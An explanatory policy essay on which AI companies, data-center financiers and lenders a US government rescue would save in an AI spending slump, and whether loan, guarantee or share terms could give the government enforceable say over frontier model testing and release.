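# Which AI companies or lenders a government rescue would save, and how much influence over AI safety each rescue would buy

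## The companies and lenders behind a frontier model, and what a rescue is

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI systems of its time, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Training such a model and running it for customers takes data centers full of specialized chips. The model's developer often rents those chips from another company, which borrowed to buy them and counts on the rent to repay its lenders. A slump in AI spending could therefore hurt the developer, the chip owner and the lenders, and a government that wanted to help would have to decide which of them to pay.

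That decision matters for AI safety as well as public finances. A government can attach terms to rescue money, which could cover how a company tests its models or when it releases them. But many of the businesses that might need the money do not train models. Most are American, so any rescue would probably come from the US government.

### Who sells what to whom

Frontier labs train the models, and the best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They sell chatbot subscriptions to the public and charge businesses to use the models in their own software. A lab that spends more than its customers pay covers the difference with money from investors, some of whom are also its suppliers.

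Hyperscalers are very large cloud companies that rent out computing worldwide, to customers ranging from ordinary firms that need storage to labs that need tens of thousands of chips. The term usually refers to Amazon, Alphabet (the parent of Google), Microsoft, Meta and Oracle. The same five are listed in *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* (2026), from the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, and in the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026). According to the Bank of England, the rest of the industry depends on how much these five spend. Their orders provide revenue for chip, hardware and data-center firms, and the capacity they build lets labs such as Anthropic and OpenAI earn money. Hyperscalers' large businesses outside AI paid for most of the early construction, but their free cash flow, the cash left over after investment, is now shrinking,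 and they are borrowing more.

Neoclouds, such as CoreWeave and Nscale, are younger and have heavy debts for their size. They mainly rent out AI chips to labs and to bigger technology companies that want more capacity than they have built. In the autumn of 2025, CoreWeave nearly doubled its backlog (the revenue it expects from signed contracts) to $55.6 billion in one quarter. Fortune (2025) attributed the increase to deals with Meta and OpenAI, among others. A year later the backlog was about $132.5 billion.

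Chipmakers sell the processors. Nvidia dominates the market for graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that perform most of the computation for training and running models. Its buyers are mostly the hyperscalers and neoclouds, and a lab may use Nvidia's chips for years without buying one.

Lenders and bondholders supply money in return for interest. Banks arrange and fund some of the loans, and bond investors such as PIMCO and BlackRock buy debt for their clients. Investment funds and insurers provide much of the rest through private credit, which means loans made outside the banks and the public bond markets. The Federal Reserve looked closely at this borrowing for the first time in November 2026. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion* that the riskier slices of data-center developers' debt sit with high-yield bond funds, life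 insurers, business development companies (investment funds that lend to businesses) and other private lenders. A government might care about these investors' and lenders' losses because they could fall on savers and policyholders.

The five groups could be divided further. The Bank of England's *All chips in!* has separate entries for companies that build applications on top of the models and for suppliers of networking, storage and cooling equipment. Merging the groups is harder to defend because they differ in what they control. A single company can still belong to several of them. Google trains frontier models through DeepMind, rents out computing through its cloud business, designs its own AI chips and holds a stake in Anthropic, a rival lab that is also its customer. A rescue of Google would therefore support a lab, a hyperscaler and a chipmaker at once. Meta likewise trains its own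 models, builds data centers and rents capacity from CoreWeave.

### Following a dollar in both directions

Suppose a subscriber pays one dollar to a lab. The lab spends part of it on staff and research and part on computing. If it rents the computing from CoreWeave for 60 cents (an invented figure, since the share differs between labs), CoreWeave spends the 60 cents on electricity, buildings, staff and debt. In the third quarter of 2026, CoreWeave had revenue of $3.661 billion and net interest expense of $846 million, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Revenue Surges 168% as Net Interest Expense Drives $709 Million Loss* (2026). Interest therefore took 23 cents of every dollar of revenue, before any repayment of the loans themselves. At that rate, about 14 cents of the subscriber's dollar would go to CoreWeave's lenders as interest.

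The chipmaker's share is harder to see because current revenue does not cover the cost of the chips. CoreWeave expects revenue of $13 billion to $13.3 billion for 2026 and plans to invest $37 billion to $39 billion, nearly three times as much. Lenders and shareholders have to advance the difference. Nvidia therefore receives much of its money before the subscriber has paid anything, and the subscriber's dollar later goes to repay those lenders and shareholders.

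On August 10, 2026, CoreWeave closed a $2.6 billion loan arranged by JPMorgan and the Japanese bank MUFG (Global Data Center Hub, 2026, *The Contracts Run Three Years. CoreWeave's Newest Debt Runs Five*). The borrower was a financing company that CoreWeave owns. It draws the money in stages to buy computing equipment for particular customer contracts, and the rent from those customers repays the loan. The contracts last about three years on average, but the loan lasts about five. For roughly the final two years of the loan, the lenders depend on CoreWeave finding new tenants, or agreeing new terms with the same ones, for chips that will by then be old.

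So a chipmaker with no further commitments is paid early, and the lenders wait longest. Loans secured by chips are still the smaller part of AI borrowing. The Bank of England found that most of the debt so far has paid for buildings and facilities, often with terms of more than ten years. Buildings last longer than chips, but a data center can also become outdated if it cannot house the newest chips.

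In some deals, a chipmaker or hyperscaler buys shares in a lab, and the lab commits to years of purchases from that investor. The BIS warned about these circular deals in June 2026, according to Quartz (2026), because companies often disclose the terms poorly and may pledge the same asset more than once. Circular deals also make revenue a weaker sign of financial health. If Nvidia invests a dollar in a lab and the lab spends it on Nvidia chips, Nvidia books a sale even though no subscriber has paid for anything.

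### Contracts that shift the risk

Three kinds of contract decide who loses when the rent stops, and a rescue proposal is hard to read without them.

A special purpose vehicle is a separate company that owns one project and borrows for it, so that the debt stays off its sponsor's books. The standard example is Hyperion, a data-center campus in Louisiana. Meta (2025) announced that funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl Capital would own 80% of the joint venture behind it and Meta 20%, and that development would cost about $27 billion. Meta runs the construction and will lease the whole campus, but a vehicle named Beignet issued the bonds. BlackRock bought more than $3 billion of them, Fortune (2025) reported, and PIMCO also bought some. The rating agency S&P gave the debt an A+, a solid investment grade, because of Meta's backing. Investors still got a yield of 6.58%, close to what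 riskier "junk" borrowers pay, so they evidently didn't consider the bonds equivalent to Meta's own. IFR's *Hyperion irony* (2026) reports that Meta's auditor, EY, accepted leaving the debt off Meta's balance sheet but labeled the decision a critical audit matter, a term for especially difficult judgments.

Under a take-or-pay contract, the customer pays for capacity whether or not it uses it. A lab that reserves 100 megawatts of computing and needs only 60 still owes rent on 100. Lenders like these contracts because the income doesn't vary with how much the chips are used, though it still depends on the customer's ability to pay. Nvidia has signed an unusual version with CoreWeave. Sacra's *Nvidia backstop fuels CoreWeave expansion* reports that, under an order form worth $6.3 billion, Nvidia must pay for any capacity CoreWeave can't sell to other customers through April 13, 2032. Nvidia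 has already been paid for the chips, so the agreement returns to it part of the risk that they won't be rented.

A residual value guarantee is a promise to make up the difference if an asset is worth less than a stated minimum. Hyperion needs one because Meta's leases initially run for only four years, and if Meta leaves, the joint venture will have an enormous campus and no tenant. Meta has therefore promised that if it leaves during the first 16 years of operation, it will, under certain conditions, make a cash payment based on the campus's value at the time, up to a cap. Suppose the guaranteed value were $20 billion, the campus would sell for only $12 billion, and the cap were $5 billion. Meta would pay $5 billion, and the remaining $3 billion would fall on the owners and, once their stake was gone, on the bondholders. *美联储重磅报告* (樊, 2026), a Chinese summary of the Federal Reserve's findings,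 notes that GPU makers often give similar guarantees on the value of chips that a buyer has pledged to its lenders.

Contracts of this sort let a company with strong credit support a weaker one without recording the support as debt. The Federal Reserve counted more than $3 trillion in such contracts and in leases that have yet to start at seven large technology companies. That figure is a maximum and is not comparable with ordinary debt. Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor, warned that in a sell-off "it is hard to know where risk resides," according to Lichtenberg. A government would face the same difficulty, because the firm that asks for help may be several contracts away from the firm that would take the loss.

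### What a rescue is

A rescue is public support that protects a firm or its creditors from losses. It comes in four basic forms, which give the government different rights.

| Form | What the government does | What it holds afterwards | When the public loses money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan | Lends cash to the firm | A claim to repayment with interest | The firm defaults and its collateral falls short |
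| Guarantee | Promises to pay the firm's lenders if the firm does not | Often a fee, and a claim on the firm if it has to pay | The firm defaults |
| Purchase of shares | Pays cash for part of the firm | A stake in the firm | The shares end up worth less than the price |
| Purchase of assets or debt | Buys chips, buildings, loans or bonds | The property, or the right to repayment | The purchase brings in less than it cost |

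Guarantees tempt governments because they cost nothing when they are signed. In November 2025 Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, suggested a federal guarantee "that allows the financing to happen" for AI infrastructure. After critics attacked the remark, she said she had meant that government should play its part. Friar was talking about construction, and no firm needed saving at the time, but a guarantee on construction debt commits the government in advance to rescuing the lenders if the project fails.

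Brookings' *OpenAI floats federal support for AI infrastructure* (2025) compares Friar's idea to the American railroads, which received land and low-interest 30-year loans under an 1862 law. Those were also subsidies for building. The public money bought the government influence only over the matters it had written into the terms. It got low rates for its own freight and passengers, but no protection for farmers in towns with a single line, who paid whatever the railroad charged. Congress did not create a regulator to deal with such abuses until 1887. The railroads also issued private bonds against the same assets that secured the public loans.

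Which form of rescue makes sense depends on whether the firm is illiquid or insolvent. A firm is illiquid when it is short of cash but owns more than it owes. For example, a neocloud might have debts of $10 billion, chips and contracts worth $14 billion, $1 billion in the bank and a $2 billion payment due on Friday. A loan of $1 billion would get it past Friday, and it could repay the loan later. A firm is insolvent when it owes more than it owns. If the same chips and contracts were worth only $6 billion, the neocloud would owe $3 billion more than it owns, even counting its cash, and another loan would only add to the debt it cannot repay. Either the creditors or the public would have to absorb that loss, the creditors by taking a haircut (an agreed cut in what they are owed).

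Illiquidity and insolvency are hard to tell apart in practice, because a neocloud's worth depends on what its chips will earn in the future. *Are the Neoclouds Done?* (Feeley, 2026) argues that GPUs lose value faster than their owners repay the loans against them, and cites a 57% fall in the market rent of Nvidia's H100 chip between late 2023 and October 2025. If that holds generally, many neoclouds that look illiquid are on their way to insolvency. The Bank of England considers the evidence mixed, since shortages have kept older chips in demand. Signs that neoclouds are struggling to raise cash are weak evidence either way. Elon Musk wrote in October 2026 that lenders had all but cut off companies without substantial income outside AI data centers, but his company SpaceX competes for the same loans to buy GPUs. In November CoreWeave ruled out new unsecured debt (debt with no collateral)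 for the time being. It raised its revenue forecast at the same time (Dina, 2026, *CoreWeave forecast rises as it rules out new unsecured debt for now*), which a firm out of cash would be unlikely to do.

The recipient of a rescue is the firm that receives the public money, while a beneficiary is anyone whose losses the money prevents. When the government lends the illiquid neocloud $1 billion, the neocloud is the recipient, but the money goes straight to its lenders, whom it would otherwise have failed to pay on time. A lab that runs its models in the neocloud's data centers also benefits, because the computers stay on. So does the chipmaker, which avoids competing with a fire sale of used GPUs.

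The government's terms bind only the neocloud that signed them, unless the government finds a way to reach the lab through the neocloud. Judging a rescue's effect on AI safety therefore requires asking which recipient would give the government influence over model development, meaning an enforceable say over what a lab trains, how it tests and secures its models, and when it releases them.

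## Tracing who would run short of money and who would be rescued

Before a government can ask anything of a recipient, it has to find out which firm is short of money and whose losses the public money would prevent. A rescue proposal may name only the firm that wants help, but the contracts show who else would lose money. The simplest way to trace those losses is to start with one missed payment and identify who has to pay next at each step.

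### From one missed rent payment to the banks

Suppose a lab rents a whole data center from a neocloud (all the figures here are invented). The neocloud set up a special purpose vehicle, which spent $10 billion on the building and its chips. The vehicle's owners put in $2 billion, senior lenders lent $6 billion, and junior lenders, who are repaid after the senior lenders in return for higher interest, lent $2 billion. The lab pays $150 million a month in rent, of which $120 million goes to the lenders. A chipmaker has given the lenders a residual value guarantee, capped at $1 billion.

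If the lab misses its January rent, it may have lost customers, but it may equally have lost investors. Hyperscalers and chip designers have put more than $100 billion into model developers and young cloud companies through circular deals, according to EconoTimes' *Fed's Barr says AI financing obligations exceed $3 trillion* (2026). The recipients depend on this money, though the sums are small for the companies investing them. The lab could therefore miss its rent because a much larger company decided to stop investing.

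The neocloud operating the data center runs short first. Its special purpose vehicle owes the lenders $120 million a month whether or not the rent arrives, and a reserve of $360 million would last until the end of March. The neocloud could add cash from its other business, but it may prefer not to, because lenders to such a vehicle can often claim only the vehicle's property. Meanwhile, it can look for another tenant or offer the lab a lower rent to keep the data center from sitting empty.

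When a guarantor has to pay depends on what it promised. If a hyperscaler had guaranteed the lab's rent, it would owe the $150 million in January, and the lenders would hardly be affected. The chipmaker in this example guaranteed only a minimum value for the property, so it owes nothing until the vehicle defaults and the lenders sell it.

The reserve is empty by April. The vehicle defaults, and the lenders sell the data center for $5 billion, half of what it cost. The loss falls first on the owners until their stake is gone, then on the junior lenders until theirs is gone, and only then on the senior lenders.

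| Who | Money at stake | Loss without the guarantee | Loss with the guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owners | $2 billion | $2 billion | $2 billion |
| Chipmaker, as guarantor | Up to $1 billion | None | $1 billion |
| Junior lenders | $2 billion | $2 billion | $2 billion |
| Senior lenders | $6 billion | $1 billion | None |

The total loss is $5 billion with or without the guarantee. The guarantee moves $1 billion of it from the senior lenders to the chipmaker, while the junior lenders rank too low to benefit. Without the guarantee, a $1 billion government payment to the vehicle in April would also go to the senior lenders, even if the government announced it as a way to save American computing capacity.

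The same government could have stepped in earlier by paying the lab's rent in January. That would have protected the owners, both groups of lenders and the chipmaker, and the lab would have kept its computers. It would have cost only $150 million in the first month. But the payments would have continued every month until the lab recovered or the government gave up, and the losses avoided in January might still have come a year later.

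The lenders' losses fall next on the people and institutions that funded them. Suppose a business development company has a $2 billion portfolio that includes $500 million of the junior debt, and that half of the $2 billion came from shareholders and half from bank loans. If the junior debt becomes worthless, the shareholders lose half their money and the banks lose nothing. The banks start to lose money only after the portfolio loses another $500 million. A life insurer's capital protects its policyholders in a similar way. A high-yield bond fund has no such cushion, so its investors lose money as soon as the bonds fall in price. If many of them ask for their money back at once, the fund may have to sell the bonds of companies that have nothing to do with AI.

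Some of these investors are already trying to get their money out. According to 樊, in the autumn of 2026 the share prices of business development companies had fallen, more money was leaving the funds than coming in, and funds were still limiting withdrawals.

A project can also fail while its tenant pays on time, if the owner cannot replace a loan that is due. Fortune's *AI data center boom sparks fears of glut amid lending frenzy* (2025) describes the risk that credit will be scarcer when today's construction loans need refinancing in three to five years. Howard Marks, a co-founder of the investment firm Oaktree, warned in the same month that a glut could make some data centers uneconomic and bankrupt some owners. Tracing a shortage therefore requires knowing when loans are due as well as when rent is.

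Outsiders can rarely tell from published accounts who would run short of money and who would be rescued. In *Data Centers*, a Markus Academy talk, Van Nieuwerburgh (2026) advised listeners to "follow the capital stack", the order in which funders are repaid, and argued that the new financing adds debt and hides risk while protecting the hyperscalers' credit ratings. *Financing the Data Center Boom*, by the law firm Cleary Gottlieb, explains hyperscalers' use of these structures in much the same way, but presents them as a service to clients. A government asked for a rescue should therefore request the lease, the guarantees, the loan agreements and a list of who holds the debt before it discusses an amount.

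### What the Federal Reserve counted

The Federal Reserve's *Financial Stability Report* of November 13, 2026 gives the best available figures on how much money is at stake. Companies had issued more than $680 billion of debt tied to advanced computing in 2026 by October, Lichtenberg reported, compared with $130 billion in all of 2023. Public debt outstanding was more than $1.1 trillion. Seven large companies (Amazon, Alphabet, Broadcom, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Oracle) had $3 trillion of commitments, made up of more than $1 trillion of leases that had not yet begun and more than $2 trillion of take-or-pay contracts and residual value guarantees. The largest US bank holding companies had close to $1 trillion of exposure to the technology firms, data-center developers, special purpose vehicles, private credit funds and utilities involved.

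These five figures add up to almost $5.8 trillion, but the total isn't useful because the figures overlap. Any of the $680 billion in new borrowing that companies have not yet repaid can also appear in the $1.1 trillion outstanding. The bank figure covers some of the same debts from the lender's side, since a bank's loan to Oracle is an asset for the bank and a debt for Oracle. Leases and bonds overlap too. When a developer borrows against a hyperscaler's lease, the future rent counts as the hyperscaler's commitment and the bonds count as debt, even though the rent will repay the bonds.

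The commitments also look larger than equivalent debt because the Fed did not discount them. It counted a dollar due in 2040 the same as a dollar due now. A lease at $1 billion a year for 15 years counts as $15 billion, but at an interest rate of 6%, a company could cover the payments by setting aside about $9.7 billion today. Some commitments may also never cost anything, such as a residual value guarantee on property that keeps its value.

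The debt figures are also incomplete. The Fed's measure of new borrowing covers public deals and privately sold securities that large institutions can trade among themselves, but not placements that a borrower makes directly with a few investors, according to EconoTimes' *AI-Related Debt Issuance Estimate Reaches $599 Billion in 2026* (2026). Much private credit is placed directly in this way. A total could therefore count some loans twice and miss others.

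Some obligations can legitimately be added together. The Bank of England added the hyperscalers' debts to their contractual commitments and got just over $4 trillion. That total is the most this one group of companies might have to pay. It isn't a forecast of losses or the size of a rescue.

News accounts differ on whether the seven firms' own debt has already passed $800 billion. Lichtenberg quotes Barr as saying in mid-November that the debt "is expected to exceed $800 billion before year's end." EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (2026) puts it above that level by the second quarter. Barr is more likely to be right, because he was citing the Fed's report and would hardly have predicted a level that the debt had reached months before. The difference matters little for a rescue, since these are mostly the companies best able to repay.

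The nearly $1 trillion of bank exposure deserves more attention, but also caution, because it combines very safe loans, such as one to Microsoft, with riskier ones, such as one to a developer with a single tenant. It also includes credit to funds whose own investors would take the first losses, as with the business development company above. The Fed described the banking system as sound and resilient.

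In a speech in Milan on November 16, *Some potential financial stability implications of artificial intelligence*, Barr (2026) described how the effects of a fall in AI investment might spread. He was less concerned about direct losses, because the debt behind the boom was still limited and the largest banks had plenty of capital, than about forced selling. Hedge funds have borrowed heavily, and after a sharp fall in prices they might have to sell quickly, which would push prices down further and force others to sell. Hedge funds' borrowing was reportedly at its highest since the data began in 2013, and a small number of funds accounted for most of it. Barr also described a slower route, in which disappointing returns lead companies to invest less and households and businesses to spend less.

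If losses stay with the owners and junior lenders of particular data centers, a government may have no need to act. But if hedge funds start dumping bonds, borrowers and investors who never lent to an AI project will also be in trouble, and within days officials will be under pressure to act.

### Why the first to fail may not be saved

Labs and neoclouds would probably run out of money first in a slump, since they lack the hyperscalers' other businesses to fall back on. But whether a government rescues a firm depends mostly on how many others its failure would hurt, and how fast.

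The government did not bail out WorldCom, a telecommunications company that went bankrupt in July 2002 after the investment boom that the Federal Reserve now compares to the building of data centers. It was the largest bankruptcy in American history at the time, but the company's network kept working while a court supervised its debts. By contrast, in September 2008 the Fed agreed to lend up to $85 billion to the insurer AIG, the day after the investment bank Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy. AIG had sold banks protection against losses on mortgage securities, and its collapse would have passed those losses back to them in the middle of a panic.

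A bankrupt lab would still have its models, and its staff could keep serving customers, as WorldCom's did. But it would have to keep paying for a great deal of computing, whereas fiber-optic cables like WorldCom's cost little to run once they are in the ground. Bankruptcy would therefore give a lab time to settle its debts only if someone, such as a hyperscaler that owns part of it, paid for the computing.

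On November 6, 2025, the day after Friar suggested a federal guarantee and then withdrew the idea, David Sacks wrote on X that there would be no federal bailout for AI. Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, reasoned that the country had at least five major frontier labs, so "if one fails, others will take its place." On November 24, he cited a newspaper's estimate that AI-related investment accounted for half of economic growth and wrote that "a reversal would risk recession."

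The two posts are consistent, because a lab can be replaceable even if the spending on data centers is not. If OpenAI failed because of its own mistakes, its customers could move to Anthropic or Google, and those companies might rent the computers it left behind. In a general slump, every lab would be cutting back and none would want OpenAI's leases. Sacks's reassurance therefore applies to the failure of one lab in a healthy market, when a government would also be under the least pressure to help.

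There are better reasons than Sacks's posts to expect officials to protect credit markets before any lab. The posts alone don't show this, because Sacks never promised to support lenders, he wrote before any crisis, and his warning about recession may have been only an argument for policies the industry already wanted.

Since 2010 the law has allowed the Federal Reserve to make emergency loans only through programs open to a broad group of borrowers, with the Treasury's approval, and has barred it from lending to insolvent firms. The Fed could design a program for companies that issue investment-grade bonds, but not one just for OpenAI. It did something similar in March 2020, when it announced that it would buy corporate bonds, and companies' borrowing costs fell weeks before it bought any. Money for a single lab would probably have to come from Congress or from another department's budget,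 which would take longer.

AI borrowing has also become a large part of the ordinary bond market. According to Lichtenberg, advanced computing accounted for about 31% of new investment-grade debt from nonfinancial companies in 2026, up from less than 6% in 2023. If investors stopped buying these bonds, officials could present help for the market as help for savers and for employers in every industry, which they could hardly do with a payment to a lab's shareholders.

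However, Barr's relative calm about direct losses implies that credit markets might come through without help, as they did after the telecommunications bust, in which case officials would rescue nobody. The American government has also supported a single company for strategic reasons. In August 2025 it agreed to take a stake of about 10% in the chipmaker Intel, even though there was no financial panic. A president who considered a lab essential to the armed forces or to competition with China might support it in the same way while its lenders took losses.

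A lab could also become so large that officials would have to consider it in order to protect lenders. If it had promised rent to enough landlords, its failure would damage many loans at once, and officials might decide that paying the rent was cheaper than supporting everyone who depended on it. The April and January choices in the example above resembled this one on a much smaller scale.

The inference is strongest for a sudden panic, when the Fed could act within days but a lab's request would have to wait for Congress. It is much weaker for a slow decline in which labs run out of money one at a time, because a lab might then merge with a rival, sell itself to a hyperscaler or go through bankruptcy while the bond market stayed calm. A lab with very large commitments is a special case in both situations.

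### The advantages of seeming too big to fail

Anton Leicht, who writes on AI policy, has argued that a lab benefits from seeming too big to fail, and it can benefit long before it gets into trouble. Suppose a developer wants to borrow $10 billion to build for a lab, and lenders would charge 9% if they expected no public help. If they believed the government would step in, they might accept 7%, saving the project $200 million a year. The government would have had no occasion to ask for anything in return, because it wouldn't have paid or promised anything.

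This is the worst arrangement for AI safety. The lab and its landlords get part of the value of a guarantee, and the public carries part of the risk, without a contract letting the government require testing or a delay before release. A public denial like Friar's isn't enough to convince lenders that there would be no rescue, because they care more about what officials would do in an emergency than about what an executive says beforehand. A lab can strengthen lenders' belief that it would be rescued just by signing contracts with more landlords, suppliers and government departments.

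It is hard to tell how confident lenders now are of a rescue. If they were sure of one, they would lend to weak borrowers at almost the same rates as to strong ones. They don't, as the Hyperion bonds showed by carrying a high yield even with Meta's support. Leicht's argument describes an incentive for labs, and it would apply even to a lab that had not yet convinced anyone it would be rescued.

Several American groups want to remove that incentive by ruling out a rescue now. *RDP Calls for Closing the Door to Any Possibility of AI Bailout* (2026), issued on November 20 by the Revolving Door Project, which monitors corporate influence on government, urges Democrats to reject public funds for the industry in advance and "under any circumstance." Sherer's *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires*, a report for the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, likewise urges policymakers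 to prepare to resist demands from big technology companies. Acting early is sensible because officials have little time to examine a request once a panic has begun, and the firms asking know far more about their contracts than the officials do.

The economic case for refusing early rests mainly on the effect on lenders. If they believed the refusal, the developer above would pay 9% again, some doubtful projects would not go ahead, and there would be less debt to go bad in a slump. Hauser and Gyauch-Lewis (2026) make a separate political case in *An AI Bailout Will Be a ‘Which Side Are You On’ Moment*. They argue that voters in an economic crisis need to feel that officials are putting them ahead of people who are already rich. They think Democrats could build a lasting majority after an AI crash, but only if the party refuses to help the industry's leaders. They could be right about the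 elections even if a refusal made the recession worse.

A government that has ruled out every payment can't trade money for influence over model development, so it would have to get that influence through legislation. Supporters of this policy could argue that legislation is the better method, since a safety rule shouldn't depend on a company being short of cash. They would be right if the government could pass such a law. Where Congress has not done so, a rescue might be one of the few times a lab would accept terms it would otherwise resist.

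The phrase "under any circumstance" also makes the promise harder to believe. The government could plausibly refuse to pay OpenAI's shareholders, but lenders know it is much less likely to do nothing while bond funds are selling everything they own and ordinary employers can't borrow. A narrower promise might be more credible, such as one that let the Fed support the bond market but barred any payment that spared a lab's shareholders or a data center's junior lenders. That promise would do less to discourage risky loans, though, because lenders could still hope for some help.

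Opponents of rescues also disagree with the industry about what counts as one. In *How Congress's Permitting Bill Doubles as an AI Bailout*, Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer (2026) call a bill a bailout when its benefits would go to the whole AI sector. By that definition, a party could refuse every loan and share purchase and still support a bailout by loosening rules.

A government could more easily keep a promise to refuse a rescue if fewer savers stood to lose. AI Now Institute's *Institute Strong Firewalls That Avert Financial Risks* proposes safeguards to stop pension funds and similar investors from buying speculative securities linked to data centers, and to require them to sell any they already own. Such a rule could keep pension funds out of the junior debt of a project with one tenant. It would be much harder to apply to the bonds of companies like Amazon and Microsoft, which are not speculative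 and which a pension fund may own because it holds a broad selection of corporate bonds.

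## Testing whether a rescue would reach model development

A government may know which firm is short of money and whose losses a payment would prevent, and still not know whether the payment would give it a say over AI models. Five questions help it find out:

1. Control: does the recipient decide which models to train and release, or can it bind the firm that does?
2. Enforceability: does the form of support carry rights that the government can enforce?
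3. Need: does the recipient need this money, or can it get it elsewhere?
4. Coverage: how much of the frontier would the terms cover?
5. Duration: do the rights outlast repayment?

### A pass and a failure on each question

OpenAI would pass the control test because it chooses its own training runs and release dates, so a promise it signed about testing would bind the people who develop its models. Beignet, the vehicle that issued the bonds for Meta's Hyperion campus, would fail because such a vehicle ordinarily has no say in what its tenant trains. It could pass only if Meta also agreed to a pass-through condition, which is a term that binds a firm other than the recipient.

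The veto that the US government obtained over parts of U.S. Steel's business in 2025 passes the enforceability test because the company's charter denies legal force to certain decisions made without the government's consent. A public pledge does not pass this test. *Catalytic Regulation* (Arbel, 2026) reports that OpenAI promised its safety team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, but later left the team with 1% or 2%. No outsider had a contract that would have let them challenge this in court.

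A right to test a model is also weak if the government can't hold up the release. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) makes this criticism of a proposed framework for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, to evaluate models before release. CAISI could not block a model, and a developer could release it if the evaluation missed its deadline.

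A government has more influence over a firm that cannot borrow elsewhere. At the end of 2008, General Motors was close to running out of cash and had no private lender. The government lent it money and, in March 2009, forced out its chief executive. Ford, which had borrowed about $23 billion in 2006, turned down the emergency loans and kept its managers. A firm with other lenders will accept safety conditions only if the government's money is cheap enough to make up for them.

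Senator Bernie Sanders's American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act would cover enough of the industry. *Scaling Sovereign Wealth* (Wu, 2026) describes the bill as claiming half of every "systemically important" AI company, from model developers to chipmakers. Rescuing one struggling lab would be too narrow, at least if the aim were to delay dangerous releases, because the other four or so American frontier labs could release equally capable models. Partial coverage is more useful for testing models, because testers who find a dangerous flaw in one lab's model can prevent the harm that model would have done, whatever the other labs do.

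Limits on executives' pay at rescued banks fail the test of duration because banks could end them by repaying the government. In June 2009 ten large banks repaid $68 billion of public money, partly to escape those limits. The government's share in U.S. Steel passes because it has no end date. According to The Daily Upside, the buyer, Nippon Steel, wanted the government's powers to end after three or four years, but officials insisted on permanent ones. Duration matters a great deal with AI because a lab that recovered could repay its rescue, and so escape the conditions, shortly before finishing a far more capable model.

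### Why the answers do not average out

Suppose officials are comparing two hypothetical proposals. In the first, the government would lend $10 billion to companies that rent computing to all five frontier labs. These companies have no other source of money, and the government could enforce its rights against them for 15 years. However, their leases don't let them control what the labs train or release. In the second, the government would lend to a single lab that could probably have raised most of the money privately. The lab expects to repay the loan in three years, and until it does, it may not release a new model without approval from government testers.

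If officials gave a point for each pass, the landlords would score four out of five and the lab two. But only the loan to the lab would give the government formal influence over models, and that influence would last three years.

A rescue gives the government formal influence only if it passes the tests for both control and enforceability. Coverage and duration determine how far that influence extends and how long it lasts. Need affects which terms the recipient will accept, so it matters most before anyone signs. Once a lab has signed a strong contract, the government can enforce it even if the lab has plenty of other lenders.

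Officials can save time by checking control and enforceability first. If a proposal fails on either, they can drop any claim that it would make AI safer and judge it as financial policy. The rescue might still be worth doing, for instance to stop a panic in the bond market.

### The rights that come with each form of support

| Form | Rights while the support lasts | If the firm breaks its promises | When the rights end |
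|---|---|---|---|
| Loan | Covenants, which are promises to do or avoid listed things | Declare a default, demand early repayment, seize collateral | On repayment |
| Guarantee | Terms the borrower must meet to qualify | Usually little, until the government has paid the lenders and can pursue the borrower | When the borrower has repaid its lenders, or the government |
| Ordinary shares | Votes in proportion to the stake | Vote to replace directors | When the government sells |
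| Share with special vetoes | Consent over listed decisions, sometimes a director | Treat the decision as invalid and go to court | On a date in the charter, or never |
| Purchase of existing debt | Whatever the old contract contains | Use the remedies the seller had | On repayment |

A loan can carry detailed safety terms, such as a covenant requiring a lab to give CAISI each new model 60 days before release. These terms may be hard to enforce. If the lab breaks them, the government can declare a default and demand its money back, but that might bankrupt the company it has just saved, so the lab may doubt that officials would do it. Smaller penalties, such as a higher interest rate or a delay in the next installment, are more credible. Collateral is of limited help, because seizing a lab's chips would give the government no control over the models already trained on them.

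With a guarantee, the government has most of its power at the start, when it sets the terms of eligibility. It can refuse to cover loans to any lab that hasn't accepted outside testing. But once lenders have advanced money relying on the guarantee, the government normally can't withdraw it if the borrower misbehaves. The government takes over the lenders' claim only after paying them, and by then the borrower has already defaulted. If it wants rights against the borrower before then, it needs a separate agreement with the borrower.

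Ordinary shares can be worth billions and still give their owner little influence over models. In the summer of 2026 OpenAI discussed giving the government 5% of the company, worth about $42.6 billion at its latest valuation, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company*. The other shareholders can outvote anyone who holds 5% of the votes. Shareholders also vote mostly to elect directors, not on whether to release a model. Even with the half of the voting shares that Sanders proposes, the government could block a shareholder resolution but not pass one alone.

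Owning shares can also weaken a government's willingness to regulate. Schneier on Security's *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026) argues that Norway's sovereign wealth fund has not steered oil companies toward greener policies despite its large stakes in them, and that Norway's dependence on those companies has held back its own climate action. Quartz reported that Senator Elizabeth Warren has raised a similar concern about AI, which is that a government with a stake in OpenAI or Anthropic has a reason to rescue the company and be lenient about safety rules. An oil-producing country would depend on oil revenue even without the fund, so the Norwegian evidence is weaker than it seems. But Warren's concern applies directly to a rescue that repays the public from a lab's profits.

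Buying existing debt gives the government the least influence over model development. If the Treasury bought Hyperion bonds from BlackRock, BlackRock would have cash, the Treasury would be owed the interest, and Meta's plans for its models would not change. To add a safety term, the Treasury would need the borrower's agreement, which it might get by letting the borrower repay later. But the borrower on the Hyperion bonds is Beignet, so the term would bind only Beignet and not Meta.

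A government can also combine loans and shares. American Action Forum notes that the Trump administration has acquired stakes in more than a dozen companies, some by converting loans into shares. In a rescue, a government could make an ordinary loan and ask for a separate share with veto rights, which it would keep after the company repaid the loan.

### What the U.S. Steel golden share covers

A golden share is a single share that carries special vetoes. Britain began using them in the 1980s to keep some control over companies it was privatizing, and they remain rare in the United States. The U.S. government got one in U.S. Steel in June 2025, as a condition of letting Nippon Steel buy the company. The government paid nothing for the share, which pays no dividends, so the deal wasn't a rescue, but it shows what a veto right can cover.

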